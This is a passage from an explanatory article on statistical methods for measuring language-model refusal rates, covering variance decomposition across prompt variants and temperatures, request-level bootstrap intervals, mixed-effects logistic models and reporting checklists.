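Wang found a similar shift between sources of noise in real data from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Most of the noise came from differences between answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.8, and from differences between questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. CRUXEval measures correctness rather than refusal, but the same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no label.

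Greedy runs still belong in the grid, because some applications use that setting and because reruns of the same prompts help detect inference nondeterminism.

### Intervals that resample whole requests

Responses to the same request tend to agree, so 5,000 responses to 100 requests carry less information than responses to 5,000 different requests. A confidence interval calculated as if the responses were independent will usually be too narrow.

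The simplest solution is a bootstrap over requests. The researcher draws 100 requests at random from the 100 in the study, allowing repeats, and keeps all the variants and responses for each one. The researcher then recalculates the refusal rate, the shift and all the variance components from this new dataset. After repeating this a thousand or more times, the researcher takes the middle 95% of the results for each quantity as its interval. Biroli and Larsen both resampled prompts for some of their intervals.

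Suppose the average refusal probability also varies across requests, with a variance of 0.03, and the overall refusal rate is 60%. With ten variants and five responses per variant, there are three candidates for the standard error.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Treat all 5,000 labels as independent | 0.69 points |
| Allow for new variants and responses, but keep the same 100 requests | 0.71 points |
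| Allow for a new set of requests as well | 1.87 points |

The last two figures apply to different claims. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formalises the distinction for test scores. A web summary, NIST's *New Report*, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the test and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider population of similar questions. For a claim about only these 100 requests, the right interval is 0.71 points either way, doubled for 95% confidence. A claim about harmful requests in general needs the larger figure, which comes from resampling whole requests.

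Miller shows the effect of grouping related items on MGSM, a test of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, and grouping the translations of each question raised it to 1.62. Close paraphrases in a collection of harmful requests resemble these translations, so the researcher should resample paraphrases of the same request together.

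More data can make confidence intervals less reliable when they ignore a source of error. In a simulation with comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model answers, Messing built ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one wording of its instructions. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained the average result over all the judges and wordings, because the intervals had narrowed around the result for a single judge and wording. Resampling requests doesn't fix this. A study with a single judge should present its interval as conditional on that judge.

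### Mixed-effects logistic models

The simple estimators work well when every variant has the same number of responses. When the numbers are uneven, or the researcher wants to analyse several kinds of edit together, a mixed-effects logistic model may be more convenient. It works with the logit of the refusal probability, log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9 and about 4.6 at 0.99. (This is a different quantity from the token scores that share the name.) For one decoding configuration, the model is

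$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{rv}) = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{edit}} + a_r + b_{rv}$$

Here β₀ sets the overall level, and β_edit is the effect of a kind of edit, such as capital letters. a describes how request r differs from the average request, and b describes how variant v differs from the average for its request. The model treats a and b as random draws from normal distributions centred on zero, and estimates the width of each distribution. Statisticians call the β terms fixed effects and a and b random effects. Judges and temperatures usually enter as fixed effects, because researchers choose them deliberately rather than sampling them from a population.

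*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a software framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses Bayesian models of this type for answers nested within questions, topics and subject areas. One advantage is partial pooling. If all five responses to a variant are refusals, its observed refusal rate is 1, but the model moves the estimate towards the rate for similar variants, because five refusals are weak evidence that the probability is exactly 1. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the approach particularly for small datasets (fewer than 20 data points per evaluation).

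With only one yes-or-no response per variant, the data contain no information about the width of the distribution of b, so a statistical model can't separate the two sources of variation any more than a simpler method can. A Bayesian program would still return an estimate, but it would reflect the researcher's assumptions.

If the statistical model includes temperature only as a fixed effect, it assumes that variants differ by the same amount on the logit scale at every temperature. But in the simple case with two possible openings, halving the temperature doubles every logit and so doubles the spread between variants. It is safer to fit each configuration separately or let the widths of the random effects differ between configurations.

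Shares of variance from these models are not comparable with the components calculated earlier. On the logit scale, the randomness of a single yes-or-no outcome has a conventional variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, whatever the refusal probability. If b has a standard deviation of 1, perturbation accounts for 1/(1 + 3.29), or 23%, of the variance within every request.

On the probability scale, the share of variance due to prompt perturbation depends on how close the request is to the border between refusal and compliance. With the same spread between variants, the share is about 17% for a request centred on a logit of 0, where refusal and compliance are equally likely, and about 4% for one centred on a logit of 4, where the refusal probability is about 0.98. The logit-scale share measures how far edits shift the odds of refusal, while the probability-scale share measures how much they change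 the labels that users and evaluators see. In Messing's MMLU data, changing to a logit model raised the share due to wording from 2.7% to 6.1%.

The normal distributions are also an assumption. Many test sets mix borderline requests with a large group that the language model always refuses, and a single bell curve may fit such a mixture badly. One can check this by simulating data from the fitted model and seeing whether they contain about as many requests with no compliant responses as the real data. Dropping the always-refused requests wouldn't solve the problem, because they are part of the population. Biroli kept such requests in his fit.

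Separating the sources of variation can reveal differences that averages hide. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, and performance varied more between questions. On questions about logical validity, more of the variation was between attempts at the same question. Two sets of harmful requests could likewise have the same refusal rate but differ greatly in how often a refused request gets an answer when someone tries it again.

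### Current practice and what to report

Few evaluations report enough to support this analysis. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated the variance due to wording, temperature and their interactions. Some gave no intervals, and others gave intervals that reflected only the variation between reruns of a fixed set of problems. According to Messing, OpenAI resamples the model's attempts at each problem to calculate the intervals in its system cards, the reports it publishes on its models' capabilities and safety. Messing adds that OpenAI acknowledges these intervals can be too narrow.

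Most of those examples measure ability rather than refusal, but the same omissions would make a refusal rate hard to interpret. NIST has also drafted guidance on running and reporting benchmark tests, which Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes as voluntary.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the decoding settings, the judge and the rule for combining attempts are part of the definition of a success rate, so two rates that differ in any of them may measure different things. The share of variance from each source also depends on what the researcher scores. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of answers but only 4% of the variance in the number of answers (fluency).

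A report on refusal should therefore state:

- the exact model version, the date of the test, and any system prompt;
- the temperature, top-p, top-k and response length limit, and how the seeds were chosen;
- where the requests came from, and the share that the model refused or answered every time;
- the editing rule, the number of variants per request, and the results of the meaning check;
- the number of responses per variant, and what happened to errors and empty answers;
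- the judge, its settings, how it treats partial answers, and its agreement with itself and with people;
- the refusal rates for the original and edited requests, with intervals that say whether they cover new requests;
- the perturbation and decoding components at each configuration, on the probability scale.

The report should include the refusal counts for each variant so that other researchers can calculate the variance components, the chance of success in several attempts, and their own intervals.

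The main result of the hypothetical study above would fit in a few lines. At a temperature of 1.0 with top-p off, the model refused 60% of the time, with a 95% interval of 56% to 64% for similar requests. Differences between typo variants of a request contributed a variance of 0.010, with an interval of 0.005 to 0.015. Differences between repeated responses to the same variant contributed 0.20, of which 0.02 came from the judge's inconsistency.
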